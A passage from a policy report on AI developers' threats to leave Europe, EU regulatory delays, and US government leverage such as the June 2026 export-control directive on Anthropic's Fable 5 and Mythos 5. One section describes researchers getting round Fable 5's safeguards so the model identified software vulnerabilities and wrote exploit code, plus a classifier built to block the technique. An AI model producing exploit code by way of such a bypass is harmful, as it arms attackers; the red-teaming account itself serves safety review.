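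The UK has kept data protection laws much like the EU's, so the text of the law can't easily explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. This is plausible, but language may also play a part, since a model that works well only in English is ready for release in the UK before it is ready for countries such as Poland.

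### How long Europeans waited, and for whom

Europeans have rarely had to wait for the best model. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, when it ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. EU users waited 71 days for the web version, but programmers in the EU could use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day. UK users never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

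Other delays were longer. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after its American launch, because Ireland's data protection authority wanted more information about it first.

A ten-week delay can cost a developer a lot. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that margins shrink once a model falls behind the frontier, so "every week of delay" uses up part of a short earning period. Ball was writing about American limits on access, but a late launch in Europe has the same effect on European sales. If a model stays competitive for 26 weeks, a ten-week delay removes nearly 40% of its most profitable period there.

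Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. The combined EU rate for the other three must therefore have been below the average of 11%. Two differences between Meta and the others could explain its higher rates. Meta owns social networks full of personal data that it wants to use for training, and it gave its Llama models away, so it lost few direct sales by keeping one out of Europe.

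Delays have generally become less common. GovAI found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. It suggests this is because developers have become more commercial, with better compliance teams and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators have clarified data protection rules. The first explanation fits the decision rule for leaving, because a developer with a growing European business has more to lose by staying away.

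In January 2025, Zach Meyers wrote in Competition Policy International that the number of services arriving late in Europe, or not at all, seemed to be growing. His impression and GovAI's count could both be right, because he was thinking partly of products such as Apple's phone features, which GovAI's count of language models leaves out.

Developers released some of their newest models only to selected partners. GovAI lists GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind as examples. It suggests that US national-security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation, after US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models.

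### Limits of the study

The causes given in the study are the researchers' judgements, based largely on public statements by companies and regulators. GovAI collected extensive feedback on the report, but it did not go through formal peer review.

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models applied during only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaking them. A developer that ignored the Act in March 2026 took a much smaller risk than one that ignores it now. The lack of delays caused by the Act so far is therefore weak evidence of what developers will do once the Commission starts fining them.

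The study's results also depend on which four companies it covers. It leaves out xAI, the Chinese developers and Apple, which complains more than almost anyone about the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that makes the largest platforms open up to competitors. The study also counts every release once, so a minor model that few people wanted has the same weight as a flagship.

### OpenAI's remark of May 2023

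On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, then still a draft, but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He worried that the Act might treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and he mentioned technical limits on what OpenAI could do.

The European Parliament's draft at the time would have required developers of large models to reduce foreseeable risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Neither requirement was obviously impossible to meet. Altman's remark was partly a warning that OpenAI might be unable to comply, but it also gave lawmakers a reason to soften the draft.

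Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Competition Policy International says technology companies that threaten to leave have tended to backtrack, and cites this episode as its example. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin later that year and signed the whole Code of Practice in 2025.

EU lawmakers didn't visibly give way. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, said there was no point in attempting blackmail, and in June the Parliament adopted a position that kept the duties for large models. The final Act also requires a summary of training data. As OpenAI wanted, it doesn't treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but the Parliament's committees had separated the two categories about two weeks before Altman spoke.

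The episode is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would ever leave the EU. Altman made the remark more than two years before any of the duties applied, and retracting it caused him only a little embarrassment. A real test would require a rule in force and a developer that had to either comply or leave.

Meta came closer to such a test. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main legal arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Meta warned in its annual report of February 2022 that it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if it couldn't transfer the data. Within days it said that it was "absolutely not threatening to leave Europe". In May 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion and gave it a few months to stop the transfers. The EU approved a new arrangement with the United States that July, before the deadline,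 so Meta never had to choose between stopping the transfers and leaving.

### Italy and ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which had not threatened to leave Italy, to stop processing the personal data of people there. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, hadn't told people how it used their data, and didn't check users' ages. Under the GDPR, a fine could have reached €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever was higher.

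OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and refunded its Italian subscribers. In April the authority gave the company a list of conditions. OpenAI published more about how it used data, gave Europeans a form to object to training on their data, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block began.

The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal and that the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. This implies Italian revenue of little more than €750,000, so OpenAI could have left Italy at almost no immediate cost.

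OpenAI brought ChatGPT back to Italy, probably for two reasons. First, the changes the Italian authority required were inexpensive. Second, the GDPR applied in every other EU country, and several of their regulators had begun asking questions about ChatGPT, so a developer that left Italy over the GDPR might soon have had to leave France and Germany too. The Italian authority's leverage therefore came partly from the rest of the European market.

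DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, responded differently in January 2025 when the same authority asked what it did with personal data. It replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. DeepSeek had few paying customers in Europe and no office there, so it risked little by answering this way.

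### Meta's multimodal Llama models

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, one that handles images as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment and did not offer to reconsider if a particular rule changed.

Meta's main concern was the GDPR, not the AI Act. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, and Meta wanted to train its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024, Ireland's data protection authority had asked Meta to delay the training.

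Meta carried out its plan when it released Llama 3.2 that September. The terms gave people living in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, no rights to the multimodal models. The terms for Llama 4, from April 2025, contained the same exclusion, which covered the whole family because every Llama 4 model was multimodal. Meta kept offering text-only Llama models in Europe. One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken more than 10^25 operations to train, so Meta wasn't simply avoiding the AI Act's threshold.

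The exclusion didn't cover people who only used a product built on the models. A hospital-software firm in Boston could build on Llama 4 and sell the result to hospitals in Lyon, while a competitor in Lyon couldn't build on the model. The terms therefore put European developers at a disadvantage while Meta's technology could still spread in Europe. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there can count as the model's provider and take on the provider's legal duties. The firm in Boston might then have to write the documentation for a model it hadn't trained.

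The regulator and Meta eventually compromised on the training data. Meta gave users clearer notices and an easier way to object, and in May 2025 the Irish authority let it start training on the public posts of adults in the EU. Meta got much of what it wanted after withholding models, but it had also changed its plans to satisfy the regulator, so it is hard to say how much withholding the models affected the result.

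### Apple's delayed features

Apple isn't a leading developer of frontier models, but it has withheld AI features from Europe more openly than any other large company. In June 2024 it said that Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, wouldn't reach European iPhones that year because of the DMA. The features arrived in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch. Apple also withheld other features of iOS 18, that year's iPhone software. Some arrived months late and others were still missing in June 2026, according to *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27* (Mitchell, 2026).

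That month Apple announced a delay in Europe, the second according to Stan (2026) in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that the next iPhone and iPad software won't include its new voice assistant in the EU, and it gave no date for a European launch.

The DMA requires Apple to let competing services work with its devices. According to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, Apple claims this would give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device" and let it act without the user's continuing control. A rival assistant might then read messages or buy things, and hackers who took it over could do the same.

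Apple proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants use the same functions as Siri with extra safeguards. The Commission didn't accept Apple's plan to launch Siri AI in Europe while introducing this intermediary over 18 months.

Commission spokesperson Ricardo Cardoso replied that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching new products in the EU, and that Apple hadn't developed compliant solutions, according to InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026). The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Apple may launch Siri AI at any time if it opens the same functions to competitors, but it doesn't want to do that on the Commission's terms.

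PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026) notes that Siri AI will still come to European Macs, and concludes that Apple's real worry is that iPhone owners will abandon Siri for Gemini or Claude. That is plausible, but the Mac release doesn't prove it. The Commission has applied the DMA's strictest duties to the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems but not the Mac's, so Apple would have made the same choice even if it cared only about privacy.

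(It is unclear whether European owners of an Apple Watch will get the new assistant. Engadget includes the watch among the devices that will have it, while InfoCom explains that the watch needs to be paired with an iPhone that has Siri AI, which would rule it out.)

Apple can continue to sell iPhones in Europe without the new assistant. The delay gives it some leverage because millions of people own an iPhone that could run the assistant, and Apple has told them that EU regulators are to blame.

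### After the Commission gained its powers

No frontier developer seems to have publicly threatened to leave the EU between 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers over GPAI providers took effect, and early December, although a less prominent remark could easily have been missed. The clearest public threat came from the Commission. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" at a briefing on 11 September, after the accidents with OpenAI's agents, and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

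Developers had good reasons to keep quiet. A threat to leave over safety rules would have been unpopular so soon after the accidents. The Commission had also asked only for information, and providing it is much easier than leaving.

A developer could still withdraw partially without announcing it. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen, so outsiders would have to compare the European and American products to find out.

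### Exits that did happen

Technology companies have sometimes carried out their threats, and many smaller companies have left without making any.

| Exit | What the law required | What the company removed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News in Spain, December 2014 | News aggregators had to pay publishers a fee that publishers couldn't waive | The Spanish news service; Google's search engine stayed | Spain let publishers negotiate individually from 2021, and the service returned in June 2022 |
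| Meta's news in Canada, August 2023 | Large platforms had to negotiate payments to news publishers | News on Facebook and Instagram; both networks stayed | Canada kept the law, and the block was still in place two years later |
| US newspaper sites in the EU, May 2018 | The GDPR's rules on readers' personal data | Access for European readers, including to the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* | Some sites returned; more than 1,000 were still blocking Europeans that summer |
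| Instapaper in the EU, May 2018 | The GDPR's rules on users' personal data | The whole app, which saves articles to read later | It returned after about two months |

Google News showed no advertisements in Spain, so it earned nothing directly, and each link would have carried a fee. Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Removing it hardly affected the rest of Meta's Canadian business because people mostly visit Facebook for other things.

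Google had also threatened to remove news over the same Canadian law, but it stayed. In November 2023 it agreed to pay news publishers C$100 million a year, and the government accepted that as enough. The two companies are similar in size, and they apparently made opposite choices because news mattered much more to Google's product, since a search engine is much worse if it can't find news.

An American newspaper earned very little advertising money from a reader in Portugal, but it risked a large fine under the GDPR. Many small apps were in the same position. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store and estimated that the law caused about a third of them to disappear, while the number of new apps fell by half. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, and many of their makers probably decided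 that rewriting an unprofitable app wasn't worth the trouble.

A frontier developer is in a different position because the model is its main product. If OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Europe, it would have no larger European business left to protect, whereas Meta still had one in Canada after it blocked news there. The payments that Spanish and Canadian publishers wanted for their articles could have kept rising, but the cost of testing a model is mostly fixed, and a large developer, unlike a small app, can spread it over many customers.

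Market size also affects whether developers leave. The EU has about 450 million people, and Canada has roughly 40 million. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that the UK's market is small enough for companies to leave if the government imposes requirements they don't already meet elsewhere. GovAI's low figure for the UK doesn't disprove this, because the UK hasn't yet passed rules specifically for frontier models.

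The exits are a better guide to whether a developer will withdraw a single product. A music generator with few European customers, or a model that a developer gives away, is much more like Google News than like ChatGPT. Meta excluded Europeans from its multimodal models, which fits this pattern because its social networks kept earning money from European advertising.

### Why the record may be misleading

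On this record, threats to leave Europe look mostly like bluffs. This may reassure the Commission more than it should, because the record includes only the threats and departures that became public.

A developer can tell an official privately that it will withhold a product, and neither side has to disclose the conversation. Other companies never enter Europe. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes a meeting in Palo Alto with an American entrepreneur who was building a tool to adapt lessons to each child. He said he wouldn't enter Europe because such a product would soon be illegal there. He was wrong about the law, which allows high-risk systems that meet its requirements, but his mistake had the same effect as a ban, and no list of delayed products would include his. Such unrecorded absences probably matter less for frontier models, since there are few developers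 and people notice when a famous model is missing.

Regulators may also make concessions before a company carries out its threat. In January 2021 Google threatened to remove its search engine from Australia over a law on payments to news publishers. The following month Facebook blocked news there for about a week. The government then amended the law to take account of deals that platforms had already made with publishers. Facebook restored the news, and Google stayed. Counting only departures could make Google's threat look like a bluff, even though pressure from both companies had helped to change the law.

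This can make the share of credible threats look much smaller than it is. Suppose ten developers threaten to leave and four mean it. The Commission recognises three of the four and drops the rules they object to. It enforces its rules against the other seven, of whom one leaves and six stay. An observer sees one of seven developers leave, about 14%, although 40% of the threats were credible. If the Commission then decided that developers were nearly always bluffing and stopped giving way, it could lose developers it would previously have kept.

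It is unclear whether threats to leave influenced the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems after prolonged complaints from companies, but European companies and governments, which weren't threatening to leave, had complained too. The rules for frontier models began to apply on schedule.

Companies' explanations for a delay can mislead in the other direction. A company short of computing power has a reason to blame EU regulation, because that sounds better than admitting to investors that it can't serve its customers. Since GovAI's researchers relied on public sources, some of their 56 regulatory cases may have had commercial causes. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), by November 2024 the DMA had come up in connection with Apple's delays, the AI Act with OpenAI's and the GDPR with Meta's. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused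 delays, so a law mentioned in connection with a delay isn't necessarily the reason for it.

Meta launched Threads, its rival to X, in the United States and the UK in July 2023 but waited until December to launch it in the EU. Competition Policy International attributes the delay to the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricted Meta's use of data from Instagram. The DMA doesn't apply in the UK, so the law explains the delay much better than general unreadiness does.

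OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024, but not in the EU, the UK or Switzerland until the end of February 2025. The AI Act can't fully explain the delay, because neither the UK nor Switzerland has it. The reason may have been data protection law, which is similar in all three, or a shortage of computing power, since OpenAI was struggling to meet demand for Sora at the time.

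Even a good comparison can't show whether a rule made a launch impossible or only less profitable. Apple Intelligence reached British iPhones in December 2024 and EU iPhones the following spring, which fits Apple's claim that the DMA caused the delay. It fits PhoneArena's suspicion equally well, because the DMA would also oblige Apple to help its competitors. To tell which explanation is right, the Commission would need Apple's internal estimates of what it would cost to make rival assistants safe and how many users Apple expected to lose to them.

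## What Washington can force developers to do

The US federal government can force a developer to stop offering a frontier model, even without a general law on such models. It did so in June 2026 with export controls, which it normally applies to things like weapons parts and advanced chips. It can also pressure developers through its own spending, the supply of chips, consumer-protection law and emergency powers over industry.

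### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards removed, and from the start Anthropic restricted it to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

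Amazon researchers soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After the government learned of this, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. A wilful violation of the export-control statute can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that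 night, including Americans and its own foreign employees. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

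Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The administration thought the company hadn't taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials could also reasonably have worried that a trick that worked for a harmless task might work for a dangerous one. But if eight other models could do the same, it's hard to see why the government restricted only Anthropic's.

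### Why Americans lost access too

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export-control system. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the rules treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For example, Northgate would make a deemed export to Portugal if it showed controlled source code to a Portuguese engineer in its Denver office, unless the engineer was a permanent resident of the United States.

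An ordinary engineering firm can comply by checking its employees' passports. Compliance is much harder for the developer of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer knows little about its users. An internet address gives a rough location and a bank card gives a billing country, but neither reveals citizenship, so a German student and an American student in the same Denver dormitory look almost identical to the developer.

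Business customers make this harder still. Companies build models into internal tools and automated agents (National Law Review, 2026), so a request may reach the developer through several layers of software. Northgate might know that a Chicago bank sent a question, but not which employee typed it.

The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. With a few months' notice, it might have asked users for passports and kept serving Americans. The EU's power over its market depends on where users are, not on their citizenship, so it doesn't create this problem.

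### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the bureau tell an individual company, in a private "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

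The directive stretched both provisions. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. It also isn't clear that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user receives only answers and the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the underlying technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have that power.

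The Commerce Department's best reply is probably the risk of distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign laboratory could get some of the technology this way without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be much more practical than recovering source code. Still, the risk of distillation is a better reason to limit suspicious bulk use than to cut off ordinary foreign users, such as a Canadian lawyer who wants a contract summarised.

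In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had skipped the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

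No court has settled any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic wasn't a party. Without a ruling, the Commerce Department can use the same legal theory against another developer. A short shutdown may well end before a judge rules on it. The 2018 Act also exempts export-control decisions from the usual form of court review, so a developer would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

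### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. The list had around 100 organisations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), which adds that the directive had also affected the National Security Agency. Fable 5 stayed unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the version with fewer safeguards. It had a small number of known users, so officials could approve them by name.

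Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter cites Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. No statute required Anthropic to make the commitments, and the Commerce Department got them because it was keeping the company's best models off the market.

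Sources disagree about whether foreign organisations still faced restrictions on Mythos 5 after that. Slaughter and May's interview says restrictions remained for non-US organisations, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that only approved American organisations could use the model. But Lutnick's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), removes the licence requirement for exports and deemed exports of both models.

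Anthropic's announcement that day explains the confusion. It confirms that the government had lifted the controls on both models, but adds that Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for some US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about other US and foreign partners. The legal restriction had therefore ended, but Anthropic still limited access through its own programme, and the government was now closely involved in expanding it. Foreign partners waiting for access were in much the same position as before. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

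The directive also gave other developers a reason to cooperate. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing process in Executive Order 14409. A developer can legally refuse such a request, but it could then face restrictions like those placed on Anthropic.

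### Federal contracts

The government can also use its position as a customer to put pressure on a developer. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A developer with this label can lose business beyond its own defence contracts, because other defence contractors may have to stop using its models in their military work.

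Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* describes separate cases in Washington and California. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case. The two sides were still in court on 2 July.

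On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. According to Chatham House, some experts saw this as a response to the dispute. Yet Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos, so parts of the government evidently still wanted the company's help.

The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and Northgate has no right to a defence contract. But the supply-chain laws are meant to protect government systems from sabotage and spying, so they are poorly suited to a dispute over contract terms. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to punish a contractor for what it says in public. A developer that sells little to the government or its contractors has less to lose.

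### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make developers report large training runs, also lets the president make a company fill certain contracts before its other orders if national defence requires it. In March 2020, Trump used this power to order General Motors to make ventilators.

During the 2026 dispute, defence officials threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic pointed out that they were calling Claude both a security risk and essential to national security. The department went ahead with the supply-chain label instead.

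If Northgate already sells Juniper, an order to serve the Pentagon before other customers would fit the Act fairly well. The president's power to make Northgate retrain Juniper to remove its safeguards is much less certain, because Northgate would have to build a product it doesn't sell. Northgate could also argue that its choices about what a model may say are protected speech. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

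### Chips

BIS is on much firmer legal ground when it controls chips, which are physical goods. In November 2026 it issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a company based in China or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

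The rule can apply to chips that are already installed. A data centre in a third country may need a new licence if it starts renting them to a Chinese laboratory, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for companies headquartered in the US.

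These controls mostly affect foreign developers. If Northgate buys its chips in the United States and uses them in Denver, it isn't exporting them, so BIS can't use the chip rules to make it test Juniper. The controls also can't reach a good Chinese model that already exists. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* mentions reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does.

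### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to report on their business even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to demand information from Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. Another FTC inquiry into AI developers became public in 2026.

An FTC inquiry can expose a company's internal documents and lead to a lawsuit, but the agency has no statute to enforce on the safety of frontier models. It would have to show that Northgate had treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, for example by advertising safeguards that Juniper didn't have. Even then, it usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on deception. It would normally seek an order requiring Northgate to change its conduct, and could seek penalties if Northgate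 broke the order.

### Compared with the EU's leverage

The American column below describes the June directive, the strongest case so far.

| | European Commission | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually months; interim measures may be faster but are untested | Hours |
| Reach | The EU market, with fines based on worldwide turnover | Users worldwide |
| Legal safeguards | Written findings, a right to reply before a fine, and appeal to the Court of Justice | No hearing beforehand, and limited court review |
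| Predictability | Published duties, some of them vague | No published standard for when officials will act |
| Escape | Give up European customers | Move the business abroad, and perhaps still depend on American chips |

The directive worked so quickly partly because officials had to do so little first. Lutnick only had to send a letter, whereas the Commission would have to give Northgate time to reply before fining it.

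A shutdown can also cost as much as a very large fine. Suppose Juniper brings in 60% of Northgate's $10 billion annual turnover. An 18-day shutdown, as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted, would cost:

$10 billion × 0.60 × 18/365 ≈ $296 million in sales

This is almost exactly the EU's maximum fine for Northgate. The real loss might be smaller, because some customers would use Northgate's older models in the meantime, or larger, if customers switched to a competitor for good.

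The Commission has the advantage in other ways, since it can inspect Juniper and fine Northgate for poor security or a missing incident report. Export controls can effectively stop a company from giving foreigners access, but they don't require it to do anything about safety. If Northgate kept Juniper inside its Denver laboratory and let only American employees use it, BIS would have little to restrict under the June theory, even if Northgate ran its tests badly.

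Developers also can't easily obey an unpublished rule in advance. The AI Act requires Northgate to evaluate Juniper, so Northgate can hire testers. After June, Northgate knows that officials may object to a jailbreak, but not how serious it has to be before they do. The company will probably consult officials more before a launch, which gives them influence over decisions that no law mentions. But it can't be sure its precautions will be enough.

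Chip policy has been unpredictable too. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on selling some advanced chips to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Ten months later, BIS tightened the rules on remote access. The EU has also revised its AI rules, but its Digital Omnibus took eight months to pass, and companies could read the proposal throughout.

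### Could a developer move to Austria?

According to an opinion article in The Recursive, Austria urged the EU after the June directive to look into attracting Anthropic to Europe. The proposal was for a stronger European presence, not a departure from the United States. An office in Vienna would leave Northgate fully under American jurisdiction.

To escape American jurisdiction, Northgate would have to move the company itself, starting with its models. Copying Juniper's weights to Vienna would be a much clearer case of exporting than having Juniper answer a question from a user there. No general rule requires a licence to export the weights, because the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have controlled some of them. But BIS could impose a licence requirement on Northgate through an "is informed" letter as soon as it heard about the move. Northgate might then have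 to leave Juniper in the United States and train a new model in Austria.

If Northgate moved its headquarters to Vienna, it would need chips there. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule doesn't ban American chips from data centres in allied countries. Northgate could therefore probably buy them at first, but BIS can add countries to its licensing list, and American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Northgate would also lose the exclusion for US companies in places like Singapore.

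Renting computing power wouldn't solve the problem. If Northgate rented servers in Frankfurt from Amazon, Amazon would still have to obey American export rules. The Recursive estimates that American companies supply about 70% of Europe's cloud market and that the United States controls roughly three-quarters of the world's frontier computing power. It gives no sources for these figures, but few people would dispute that Europe depends heavily on American suppliers.

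Northgate also has to weigh the cost of moving against the risk it removes. If it expects a 10% chance each year of another 18-day shutdown, the expected loss is about $30 million in sales a year, and a $2 billion move to Austria would make little sense. With the same chance of a year-long shutdown, the expected loss would be $600 million a year, and moving could pay for itself within a few years if it removed the risk entirely. But Northgate would still need American chips and would probably still want American customers, so much of the risk would remain after the move.

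An established American developer's threat to relocate is therefore not very credible. A new company has more choice about where to locate, because it has no weights to export and can hire its first engineers in Europe. Mistral AI did this in Paris, although it still uses Nvidia's chips.

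## US trade pressure and Europe's dependence on American models

The Commission can restrict Juniper in Europe, but it might hesitate for two reasons. The US government could retaliate with tariffs on European cars or wine, and European companies that use Juniper would need another model, which would probably be American too.

### Tariff threats over digital rules

In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), Trump promised tariffs and other responses when a foreign government imposes a burden on American companies that is "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds". The memorandum never mentions AI, but it covers any regulation that could inhibit an American company's growth, which is broad enough to include the AI Act. Separately, the US mission to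 the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to criticise the AI Act's draft Code of Practice. The Commission still published the Code three months later.

In July 2025 Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, agreed a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland. The two sides set out its terms on 21 August in the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (European Commission, 2025). The deal caps American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU agreed not to introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies would charge firms like Google for carrying their traffic. The statement isn't legally binding (GMF, 2025), and it doesn't mention the AI Act. On 25 August Trump threatened new tariffs, and limits on exports of American chips, against countries with digital taxes or regulations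 he considered discriminatory.

In September 2025 the Commission reportedly held back a fine on Google for several days because its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, feared the effect on the EU-US trade deal. It then imposed the fine, and Trump responded by threatening an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Section 301 lets the US Trade Representative open an investigation, decide alone that a foreign practice is unfair, and impose tariffs without a ruling from the World Trade Organization (European Law Blog, *A ‘Section 301 à l’Européenne’ for Semiconductors*).

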